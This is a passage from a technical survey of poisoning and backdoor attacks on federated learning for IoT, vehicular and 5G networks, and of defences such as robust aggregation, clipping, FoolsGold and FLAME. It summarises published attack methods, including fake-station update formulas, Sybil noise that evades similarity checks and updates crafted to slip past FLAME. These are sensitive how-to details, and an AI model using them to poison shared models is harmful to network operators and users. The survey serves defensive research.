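Alkazaz tested FedSecure on two public datasets, CIC-IoT2023 and ToN-IoT, with 100 simulated clients, 10 of which the server picked each round. With 30% of clients malicious and moderately skewed data, a backdoor that made attacks look benign succeeded 12% of the time under FedSecure and 91% under plain averaging. In the hardest label-flipping test, with 40% of clients malicious and more skewed data (α = 0.1), FedSecure had an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for Krum.

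With 40% of clients malicious and ten clients per round, attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 15% of rounds. Their updates could then form the main group, and FedSecure would discard the honest ones. Alkazaz acknowledges this weakness when attackers approach a majority, and that attackers who imitate honest updates could evade the filter. The experiments did not test such imitation.

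Some of the results conflict. With α = 0.1 and 30% of clients malicious, FedSecure reaches an F1 score of 0.80 after 98 rounds in one test but scores 0.75 in another. Krum also reaches 0.80 in the first test, although it scored only 0.64 on equally skewed data with no attack. The paper doesn't specify the backdoor's trigger, so it is unclear whether real traffic could contain the trigger.

*Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection*, published in 2025, bases its defence on the relationships between clients. The server draws a graph in which each client is a node, with links between clients that communicate or have similar traffic. A graph attention network, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each link, then assigns every client a trust score. The server multiplies this score each round by

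exp(−λ × ‖update − average update‖²),

where λ sets how quickly trust falls. It also rejects updates that are unusually far from earlier legitimate ones.

That factor is never greater than one, so by itself it can only lower a client's trust. An honest device with unusual traffic would lose trust round after round. To draw the graph, the server also needs a summary of each client's traffic, which reveals some of what federated learning is supposed to keep private. A malicious client could falsify its summary.

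The method's accuracy was 0.940 on N-BaIoT, a public dataset of botnet traffic, and 0.910 on CIC-ToN-IoT, compared with 0.892 and 0.867 for plain averaging. In tests with up to 40% of clients poisoned, accuracy stayed high until about 20% and then fell more noticeably. The paper gives no attack success rate, so a backdoor could have survived without lowering accuracy much. The 0.910 score is also the same as the one the paper lists elsewhere for training with no attack, so it may not measure resistance to poisoning.

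*When Does Trust Help?* (October 2026) evaluated trust-based defences for federated intrusion detection under a stricter protocol, meant to prevent test data from leaking into training. The defences preserved the detector's usefulness on ordinary traffic and helped against moderate backdoors, but they failed against strong ones.

### Fake base stations and traffic forecasts

An operator might allocate capacity using mobile traffic forecasts from a model that its base stations train jointly. Wrong forecasts could cause congestion in some places and waste capacity in others.

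Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, proposed an attack that uses fake base stations. Despite its name, fake traffic injection, it does not need fabricated traffic. Each fake station sends the model

η × b + (1 − η) × w,

where w is the current shared model, b is a base model towards which the attacker wants to pull it, and η sets the strength of the attack. With η = 10, the fake model goes ten times as far as the base model in the same direction. If a parameter is 1.0 in the shared model and 0.2 in the base model, the fake stations send −7.

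The experiments simulated federated learning across 100 randomly chosen base stations, using real traffic records from Milan. The average forecasting error was 0.211 without an attack. With 20% fake stations, it reached the reporting cap of 100 under eight of the nine aggregation rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. With 10% fake stations, the error under the median rose only to 0.258.

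Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence, GLID, which treats each parameter separately. By default, it converts the range within three standard deviations of the mean submitted value into percentiles and discards values outside them. It then averages the rest, giving more weight to values near the mean. GLID kept the error at about 0.21 under five older attacks. Under the new attack, the error was 72.4, which is below the cap but more than 300 times its normal level. The best percentile setting lowered it only to 71.3.

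GLID may fail here partly because the fake values distort the mean and standard deviation it uses to detect them. If 80% of stations send 1.0 and 20% send −7, the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 3.2. The fake values are then exactly two standard deviations from the mean, so GLID keeps them. It would also keep them if they were −7,000, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. In the −7 example, GLID's weighting still helps by raising the average from −0.6 to about 0.53. The distortion can't be the whole explanation, because GLID stopped one of the older attacks, in which all the fake stations also send the same extreme update.

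It is also doubtful that an attacker could easily add fake base stations. Zhang and colleagues argue that they are cheap to build from open-source software. Phones may connect to such stations, but for this attack the operator's own server must accept them, and it can require credentials from every station. The attacker seems more likely to be an insider or to use stolen credentials.

### Poison that spreads between vehicles

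Vehicles that are often out of coverage may train without a server. Each vehicle averages its model with those of the vehicles in radio range, then shares the result with other vehicles it meets. If a poisoned vehicle shares its model with a neighbour, the neighbour can pass the damage on to vehicles the attacker has never met.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested this on VeReMi Extension, a public dataset of simulated messages between vehicles. The model had to recognise messages from attackers who flood the network. A wrong output could let such messages through or discard a genuine safety warning. Of the 100 vehicles, 94 had data, and sharing models raised their average accuracy from 0.68 to 0.80.

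The attacker then flipped the labels in the vehicles that had been most accurate when training alone.

| Vehicles with all labels flipped | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 94 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 25 of 94 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 47 of 94 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 70 of 94 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

With half of the vehicles poisoned, average accuracy was slightly below the 0.68 that vehicles reached alone with clean data, so sharing models had become harmful. Demir and colleagues also tested jamming, in which the attacker blocks vehicles from receiving models. Jamming every vehicle removed the benefit of sharing, but average accuracy was still 0.68 because each vehicle could continue to train on its own data.

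Even the smallest of these attacks affected more than a quarter of the vehicles with data. The attacker would also have to know which vehicles were the most accurate. The figures for individual vehicles are uncertain because each vehicle had only 36 test messages on average.

### Devices that pretend to move

The 5G core has a Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which trains and runs models on network data. It can predict where subscribers will go so that the network can prepare capacity there. False predictions would lead the network to reserve capacity in the wrong places and could disrupt connections as people move.

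*Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fakes a subscriber's movements without the attacker having to travel. The attacker gives two devices the same cloned subscriber identity and places them near different base stations. The devices connect in turn, so the network records one subscriber jumping back and forth. In a simulation with 10,000 subscribers for each type of movement and an Indian operator's base-station layout, 100 attacking devices reduced prediction accuracy for commuters from 75% to 40%.

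Predictions for genuine subscribers did not get worse. Overall accuracy fell only because it included the attackers' own unpredictable jumps. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that an operator might mistake the fall for a change in people's habits and retrain the model on the false data, but their experiments attacked a model that was already trained and was not federated.

The data for their defence do show how a few devices can dominate a training set. The 200 attacking devices, 2% of the total, produced 142,560 connection events (56%), while 10,000 simulated commuters produced 110,811. If base stations trained a similar model together and the server weighted each station by its number of examples, such devices could greatly increase the weight of a station that recorded their events.

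A simple clustering method separated the attackers because they stayed connected for the same time at each stop. An attacker could vary these times, but longer stays would mean fewer false events. An operator could also reject physically impossible jumps, which would force the attacker to use nearby base stations or wait longer between connections.

### Poisoning radio measurements by jamming

In spectrum sharing, devices look for radio channels that the main user has left idle. They can use federated learning to train a model that recognises free channels from samples of the radio signal. Mistaking a free channel for a busy one wastes capacity, and the opposite mistake causes interference.

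Vo, Dayaratne and colleagues (2024), in *Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, point out that an attacker can poison federated training for spectrum sharing without taking over any device. A jammer transmits noise, and honest devices nearby record it and train on it. Jamming many channels at once makes the model less reliable overall. A targeted attack jams a single channel. If the model learns that this channel is always busy, other devices avoid it and the attacker can use it alone.

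The jammers that Vo and colleagues describe for today's Wi-Fi have a range of 2 to 35 metres. At one million devices per square kilometre, the lower of the densities they cite for 6G, about 3,800 devices would be within 35 metres of a jammer. If many of those devices take part in training, one jammer could affect far more clients than most attackers could afford to buy or hijack. The effect would be local, so the attacker would still have only a small share of a nationwide federation.

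The evidence for this attack is limited. Vo and colleagues wrote mainly about future risks, and their only experiment is a small simulation of four channels in a 4G IoT network. They found that both kinds of jamming reduced the model's precision, but they did not test how long the damage lasts. Models that choose an antenna beam or compress channel measurements also learn from received signals, so a jammer could in principle poison their training data too.

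A server could discard updates from jammed devices, but it would lose its information about which channels are free in that area. Vo and colleagues suggest that devices check their own measurements instead, by comparing new samples with older ones and with the shared model's predictions. This would be difficult for a device that has just moved, because its genuine measurements may also differ from all its earlier ones.

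## Replacing the average with a robust one

A server that averages updates gives every client unlimited influence over the shared model. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of bad updates. These rules work well when honest clients send similar updates, but IoT clients often hold very different data, so their updates differ too.

### How one client controls the mean

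Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients send updates. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the attacker sends 10. The honest mean is 1.075, but the mean of all five is 2.86. As in model replacement, the attacker can choose the final mean. The honest updates add up to 4.3, so to make the mean −5, the attacker sends 5 × (−5) − 4.3 = −29.3.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proved that this attack works on any weighted sum in which every client has a fixed, nonzero weight. To give the attacker a weight of zero, the server would first have to know which client is the attacker.

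### Four robust rules

The table defines four rules for n clients, of which at most f are bad. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) applied the geometric median to federated learning. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum.

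| Rule | What the server returns | Bad clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter k, median(x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ) | f < n/2 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the sum of the values left after removing the b largest and b smallest, divided by n − 2b | f ≤ b, with b < n/2 |
| Geometric median | The point z that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖ | f < n/2 |
| Krum | The update xᵢ with the lowest score, where the score is the sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | f < (n − 2)/2 |

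For the five updates above, the median is 1.1. A trimmed mean with b = 1 drops 0.9 and 10 and averages the rest, which gives about 1.13. With f = 1, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 lies 0.1 from both 0.9 and 1.1, so its score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.05, 1.3 scores 0.13 and 10 scores about 155, so Krum returns 1.0. None of the three results would change if the attacker sent 10,000 instead of 10.

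Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers can defeat a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one attacker sends 100 alongside the same four honest updates, and a second sends 20.86, which is then the mean of all six updates. The mean of a set has the smallest total squared distance to its members, so the simpler rule picks 20.86.

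With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, but with more it can differ a great deal from the coordinate-wise median. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. The server finds the geometric median by averaging the updates repeatedly, each time giving less weight to those far from its current estimate. Because every step is a weighted average, Pillutla and colleagues could run the method under secure aggregation with about three times the communication, and *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2021) adapted it to sums formed by overlapping radio signals.

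The limits in the table apply to the clients in one round, not to the whole fleet. If 20% of a large fleet is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, about 12% of rounds will include more than the three malicious clients Krum can tolerate, and about 3% will include more than the four the median can tolerate. With 100 clients per round, the number of malicious clients almost never exceeds either limit. For a weighted geometric median, the limit is half of the total weight, so a single client could exceed it by exaggerating its number of examples.

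Krum and the trimmed mean also require a guess at the number of attackers, b. If b is set to 1 but two attackers send 10 while three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the trimmed mean is about 4.03.

### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and the attacker sends 1.25. The trimmed mean drops the honest 3.0 and keeps the attacker's update.

| Result | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends 1.25, one honest device sends 3.0 |
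|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest updates | 1.075 | 1.5 |
| Mean of all updates | 2.86 | 1.45 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the second case, plain averaging comes closer to the honest mean than any of the robust rules. Little of this is due to the attacker, since the trimmed mean of the four honest updates alone would be 1.05.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same problem when they trained models on handwritten digits. They first gave 20 honest clients non-IID data in which some digits were much rarer than others. In a second test, they made the digits equally common and added an attack called mimic, in which 5 of 25 clients copied the update of one honest client. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

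| Rule | No attack, IID | No attack, non-IID | Mimic, IID | Mimic, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

With non-IID data and no attacker, using the median lowered accuracy by 18 points. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the models trained with Krum and the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits. Plain averaging did better than all three under the mimic attack, in which attackers copy one client's update. In an average, the copies only make that client's data count several times, but with Krum and the medians, the result may match the copies so closely that the other clients' data has no effect.

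Centred clipping lost the least among the robust rules. It limits how far each update can be from a starting guess, usually the previous round's result, and then averages the results. With a guess of 1.1 and a limit of 0.5, the rule treats both the attacker's 10 and the honest 3.0 as 1.6. It gives 1.18 and 1.17 in the two five-client examples. The unusual device keeps some influence, but no more than an attacker would have. The server has to choose the limit, and a good value depends on how much honest clients differ.

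### What the convergence guarantees assume

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if honest clients draw their data independently from the same distribution. They also required that

η × (typical distance of an honest gradient from the true gradient) < (length of the true gradient),

where the gradient gives the direction and steepness of the change in the model's error, and η depends on n and f. With 2 bad clients among 20, η is about 7.1, so honest gradients must typically lie within a seventh of the true gradient's length. This gets harder as training proceeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random differences remain.

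*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example of how the median can fail when honest updates differ too much. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though most clients are honest.

Yin and colleagues also assumed IID data. For well-behaved problems, they showed that the trimmed mean's error is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

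(attacker share) / √(examples per client) + 1 / √(total examples),

and that no method can do substantially better. With 1,000 clients, 100 examples each and 10% attackers, the first term is 0.01 and the second about 0.003. If every client had 100 times as many examples, both terms would be ten times smaller. Honest clients with IID data become more alike as they collect more data, which leaves an attacker less room to hide.

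The formula leaves out the number of parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), for a model with d parameters, the error of the median and trimmed mean can be √d times the best possible error unless honest updates meet stricter conditions. With a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the best possible error.

Most of these proofs also assume that a client sends one gradient per round, computed on the current model. In federated averaging, clients take many local steps before sending an update, which lets the models of clients with non-IID data drift further apart.

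### The error no rule can remove

The second five-client example also shows why some error is unavoidable. The server receives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.25 and 3.0. The honest mean is 1.5 if the attacker sent 1.25, and about 1.06 if the attacker sent 3.0. The server can't tell which case it is in, so it minimizes its worst-case error by returning the midpoint, about 1.28, which is off by about 0.22 either way.

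Karimireddy and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Let δ be the share of bad clients and ζ² the largest allowed average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. For any training method, there are cases in which the squared gradient of the final model is at least proportional to

δ × ζ².

A gradient of zero would mean training had finished, so this is an error floor that more rounds do not lower. More data per client does not lower it either if the clients' underlying distributions differ.

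Researchers compare individual rules by a robustness coefficient, κ, the smallest number for which

(distance from the result to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest updates from their mean)

holds for every possible set of updates. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose four clients send 0 and a fifth sends 1. If the fifth is the attacker, the honest clients agree perfectly and the rule must return 0. If the fifth is honest and one of the others is the attacker, the honest mean is 0.25, but the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the honest spread of 0.1875, and f/(n − 2f) is also 1/3.

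*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that the trimmed mean comes close to this limit when well under half of clients are attackers. Krum and both medians have weaker guarantees, because their coefficients do not approach zero even when attackers are very rare.

Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, had no such guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. With 10 bad clients among 100, their formulas put κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it keeps 90 updates. No rule can have a κ below 0.125. The two ranges overlap, so the proof does not show that Multi-Krum is better in this case, although it usually performs better in experiments.

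Non-IID data also lower the share of attackers that any method can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allowed the differences between honest clients to be larger when the model is far from its best. They assumed that the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean is at most

G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)².

No method can then guarantee a useful result unless the attacker share is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that limit, the error floor is proportional to

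G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

The limit is the usual one half if B is zero and one quarter if B² is 2. When B² is 2, raising the number of attackers from 10 to 20 in a group of 100 multiplies the floor by six.

They also trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of only one digit. The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, even with an extra step to make updates more alike. Operators should therefore expect a lower limit on non-IID data than the "just under half" quoted in papers.

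Training can avoid the floor if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all their gradients then shrink to zero together and G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model if the attacker share is small enough. They consider such a perfect fit realistic for very large neural networks. It seems less likely for the small models that sensors can run, and impossible if two clients give different labels to the same input.

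### Momentum, groups and neighbours

Three additions make robust rules work better on non-IID data, mainly by making the updates more alike before the server combines them.

The first is client momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average,

m(t) = β × m(t−1) + (1 − β) × g(t).

With β = 0.9, client momentum averages over roughly the last ten gradients. This removes much of the random variation that attacks such as *A Little Is Enough* exploit, but not the differences caused by clients' conditions, such as snow or sun. The analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues also assumes that every client takes part in every round, whereas a sensor selected once in 100 rounds would be averaging very old gradients.

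Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging groups of s clients reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of s, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and groups of two, up to 5 of the 13 groups contain an attacker, so the share of corrupted inputs can rise from 20% to 38%. In the mimic test on non-IID data, groups of two raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2%, while Krum's rose from 37.3% to only 53.2%.

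In nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, instead of averaging random groups. It then applies a robust rule. Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits with 4 attackers among 17 clients and very skewed data (α = 0.1). All clients used momentum. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy (%) across five attacks.

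| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Neighbour mixing was clearly the best of the three, but its best result was still 19 points below the 98% accuracy reached without an attack. The figures somewhat overstate performance because they use the highest accuracy at any point in training. Bucketing made the geometric median perform worse, which is consistent with bucketing's weakness of spreading attackers across groups.

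The proof for neighbour mixing is less reassuring than the experiment. It guarantees a new coefficient of at most

8f / (n − f) × (κ + 1).

With 1 attacker among 100 clients, neighbour mixing lowers a κ of 1 to about 0.16. With 4 attackers among 17 clients, the bound's leading factor is about 2.5, so the guaranteed coefficient is worse than the original. Neighbour mixing also requires the server to compare every pair of updates, as Krum does. This is trivial for 10 clients, but 5,000 clients require about 12.5 million comparisons.

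Neither grouping nor mixing helps the unusual device in the five-client example. Neighbour mixing turns the four lower updates into 1.06 and the honest 3.0 into 1.59. The trimmed mean of these is 1.06, which is further from the honest mean of 1.5 than before. With groups of two, the group that includes 3.0 always has the highest average, so that average is never the median.

### Clustering around known honest clients

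Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, a paper from May 2026, take a different approach. Their server knows that at least two particular clients are honest and uses them as a reference:

1. It reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates differ most.
2. It groups nearby points into clusters, with a radius based on the distances between known honest clients, and finds the cluster that contains or lies closest to them.
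3. It discards the other clusters, as well as members of the chosen cluster that are too far from every known honest client. It keeps isolated points for now.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the cluster, which can link isolated honest updates to it.
5. The server clusters the points again, discards those still outside and averages the original updates of the rest.

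The table shows accuracy in per cent on small colour photographs with 20 clients. Each malicious client decided in every round whether to attack, so 10% and 60% are upper limits on the share of clients attacking in any round.

| Rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough*, 10% | Min-Max, 10% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 15.6 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.1 |
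| Coordinate-wise median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 17.1 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

With two attackers among 20 clients, the median and trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. Krum resisted the attacks but lost 8.5 points when there was no attack. EnCAgg lost little in any column. On a news-recommendation task with 50 clients, EnCAgg's main ranking score fell only from 65.25 to 62.34 as the attacker share rose from 5% to 80%.

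EnCAgg can cope with a malicious majority because it relies on known honest clients as well as on updates. When 60% of clients are malicious, only 8 of the 20 are honest, and the method assumes that the server knows two to four of them, which is a lot for so small a group. An operator could install a few guarded devices for this purpose, but their data would have to resemble everyone else's, or the server might discard honest devices in unusual places. Zhang and colleagues do not state how skewed the image data were, so it is hard to judge this risk from their results.

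The method was tested against an attacker who knows how it works, keeps malicious updates close to honest ones in the two directions the server examines, and makes the harmful changes in the other directions. In this test, apparently on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 94.7% with 60% of clients malicious. The tests did not include a backdoor attack.

### Why a small average error can hide a backdoor

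The guarantees above limit the distance between the server's result and the honest mean, but not the direction of the error. In the earlier example with a million independently varying parameters, honest updates typically lie about 1,000σ from their mean, where σ is the standard deviation of each parameter. With 2 attackers among 20 clients, even a rule with the lowest possible κ, 0.125, may be wrong by √0.125 × 1,000σ, or about 354σ. The bound allows all of this error to lie in one direction, in which honest clients typically differ by only σ, so a backdoor that depends on a few directions could easily fit within the bound.

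Rules that treat each parameter separately are stricter, but small shifts can add up over many rounds. Suppose seven honest clients send −0.003, −0.002, −0.001, 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 for one parameter, and two attackers send large positive numbers. The median moves from 0 to 0.001. If the attackers take part in 100 such rounds and honest training does not push the parameter back, the parameter moves by 0.1. The Neurotoxin attack targets parameters that honest clients rarely change much, where honest training would do little to reverse the shift.

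The convergence proofs are also limited because they measure success by the model's error on the honest clients' data. If no honest client has an image with the trigger, a model can reach the lowest possible error on those data and still contain a backdoor. If one honest example in 10,000 has the trigger, misclassifying every such example lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Karimireddy and colleagues state that their work concerns overall accuracy and describe backdoors on non-IID data as an open problem.

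### Must a rule admit harm or exclude honest devices?

As argued earlier, a rule that uses only updates must either admit some harm or exclude some honest devices. The theorems of Karimireddy and colleagues and of Allouah and colleagues confirm this for the worst case with non-IID data. In practice, a rule usually does some of both. Centred clipping, for example, admits a little harm and reduces the influence of unusual devices. EnCAgg is not a counterexample, because it needs to know some honest clients in advance.

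How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim and share of the clients. For an untargeted attack, the smallest possible κ is about 0.001 if 0.1% of the clients in a round are malicious, and 0.33 if 20% are. At the smaller share, Krum or the median may reduce accuracy more than the attacker could under a gentler rule such as clipping. A low error floor is much less reassuring against a backdoor attack, because the harm is confined to inputs that barely affect the average error.

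## Finding and removing backdoors

Robust aggregation rules limit the average error an attacker can cause, but a backdoor can fit within that limit. Defences designed for backdoors look for more specific signs, such as an unusually large update or a group of clients that behave too much alike. Others skip detection and repair the finished model. All of these defences rely on assumptions about the attacker, who can try to violate them if he or she knows the defence.

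### Clipping updates and adding noise

Norm clipping limits the overlong updates of model replacement without requiring the server to decide which ones are malicious. The server replaces every update u with

u / max(1, ‖u‖ / M),

where M is the longest update it allows. Shorter updates stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length M without changing direction.

Suppose the bound M on an update's length is 3, a round has 30 clients, and an attacker wants to move the shared model by a distance of 1. The attacker sends an update of length 30. The server scales it down to length 3, so after averaging it moves the model by only 3/30 = 0.1, and the attacker needs about ten rounds to move it the full distance. An honest update of length 2 is below the bound, so the server leaves it unchanged.

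*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested this bound on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with one malicious client among the 30 in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A bound of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise to every parameter. The paper gives no method for choosing the bound or the noise.

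Noise works poorly against a persistent attacker because the malicious shifts all point the same way. Over 100 rounds, shifts of 0.1 add up to 10 unless honest training reverses them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 adds up to only about 0.25 in that direction.

Clipping relies on backdoors needing larger updates than honest training does. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) got around it with one malicious client in 20, which scaled each update to exactly the clipping bound. The backdoor succeeded 90.5% of the time, and they report that any bound loose enough for useful training failed in the same way. Clipping probably did better in the earlier result because honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens from the targeted people, which counteracted the backdoor.

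### Penalising clients that resemble one another

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed a defence called FoolsGold. It assumes that an attacker's clients share a goal and therefore resemble each other more than honest clients do. The server takes four steps:

1. It adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every two totals, giving most weight to the parameters that most affect the model's output.
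3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other. If two clients resemble each other but one has a lower highest score, the server reduces the similarity it counts against that client. This protects honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker.
4. It gives each client a weight, α, of one minus its highest remaining similarity. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, replaces each with ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5, and cuts the results off at 0 and 1.

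Suppose two Sybil identities have a similarity of 0.95, and the most distinctive honest client has a similarity of at most 0.2 to any other client. Their weights start at 0.05 and 0.8 and are rescaled to 0.0625 and 1. The formula gives about −2.2 for the Sybils, so their final weight is 0.

FoolsGold does not need an estimate of the number of attackers. In one test, it stopped 990 Sybil identities from making a model classify ones as sevens, although there were only 10 honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other client sends similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum for that case.

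FoolsGold assumes that honest clients' updates differ, which is doubtful for IoT fleets, where identical devices may record similar data. Fung and colleagues found that honest clients with the same mix of data still differed enough, because each trained on random batches. But Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, tested FoolsGold against a backdoor trained to stay close to the shared model. FoolsGold stopped the backdoor among Reddit users, whose writing differs a great deal, but the attack success rate was 100% on photographs and on IoT traffic.

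Attackers can also make their clients look different from each other. If the intended update is a, two Sybils can send a + ζ and a − ζ, where ζ is random noise that cancels in the sum. If a has length 1 and ζ has length 3 at a right angle to it, the similarity of the two updates is (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the most important parameters. The attack failed when the comparison used fewer than 10% of the parameters, but when it used only 1%, honest clients also began to look like colluders and accuracy fell.

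Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues extended this attack in *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, a paper about networks beyond 5G. Their malicious clients worked in groups of four, and each replaced a tenth of the values in its update with noise, choosing values that were unimportant to the model. Two clients in each group used noise vectors at right angles to each other, and the other two used the negatives of those vectors. With 12 malicious clients among 40, the attack succeeded in 65% of runs when the noise was scaled to 80 times the average size of a client's parameter changes, and in every run at 95 times and above. FoolsGold then gave the attackers more weight than the honest clients, because the attackers' updates looked less alike.

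The experiment used label flipping on handwritten digits rather than a triggered backdoor, and did not simulate a mobile network. It is also unclear whether the attack would defeat the version of FoolsGold that compares only important parameters. Siriwardhana and colleagues argue that a server needs data to identify those parameters, but Fung and colleagues identified them from the shared model's output layer.

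Their proposed fix relies on the noise making updates larger. The server divides the updates into two groups by average size and discards the larger ones if the groups differ by more than a set ratio. Otherwise it uses FoolsGold. Ratios of up to 1.5 stopped the noisy attack in every run with 12 attackers. However, the honest clients in these tests all had IID data. On a real IoT network, their updates could easily differ in size by more than that.

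### Discarding clients that differ from the majority

FLAME assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates point in similar directions. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It measures the angles between all pairs of submitted models and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them. It discards the rest.
2. It finds the median length, S, of all the updates, including those it discarded, and clips the remaining ones to S.
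3. It averages them and adds random noise with a standard deviation proportional to S.

The first two steps are meant to reduce the noise needed. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on an intrusion detector for IoT traffic, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Noise level | Noise alone | With filtering | With filtering and clipping |
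|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that made the detector unusable. The full FLAME method removed it at the lowest noise level, with no loss of accuracy. In a wider test with 13 kinds of Mirai attack traffic and 78 devices, FLAME stopped every backdoor, and accuracy on clean data was 99.8%.

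In another test, Nguyen and colleagues gave 80 malicious clients out of 200 randomly varying amounts of poisoned data, which left no clear gap between honest and malicious models. Based on the published rates, the filter accepted about 75 of the 80 malicious models and discarded about 80 of the 120 honest ones. Clipping and noise still removed the backdoor without reducing accuracy on this task. In a fleet with more varied data, losing two thirds of the honest clients could lower accuracy.

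FLAME fails when malicious clients form a majority, but attackers who know how it works need far fewer clients. Fenaux and colleagues trained malicious clients to match the direction of the accepted cluster while keeping their updates large enough to survive the noise. The attack succeeded 55.6% of the time with two such clients among 20, and 98.3% of the time with eight.

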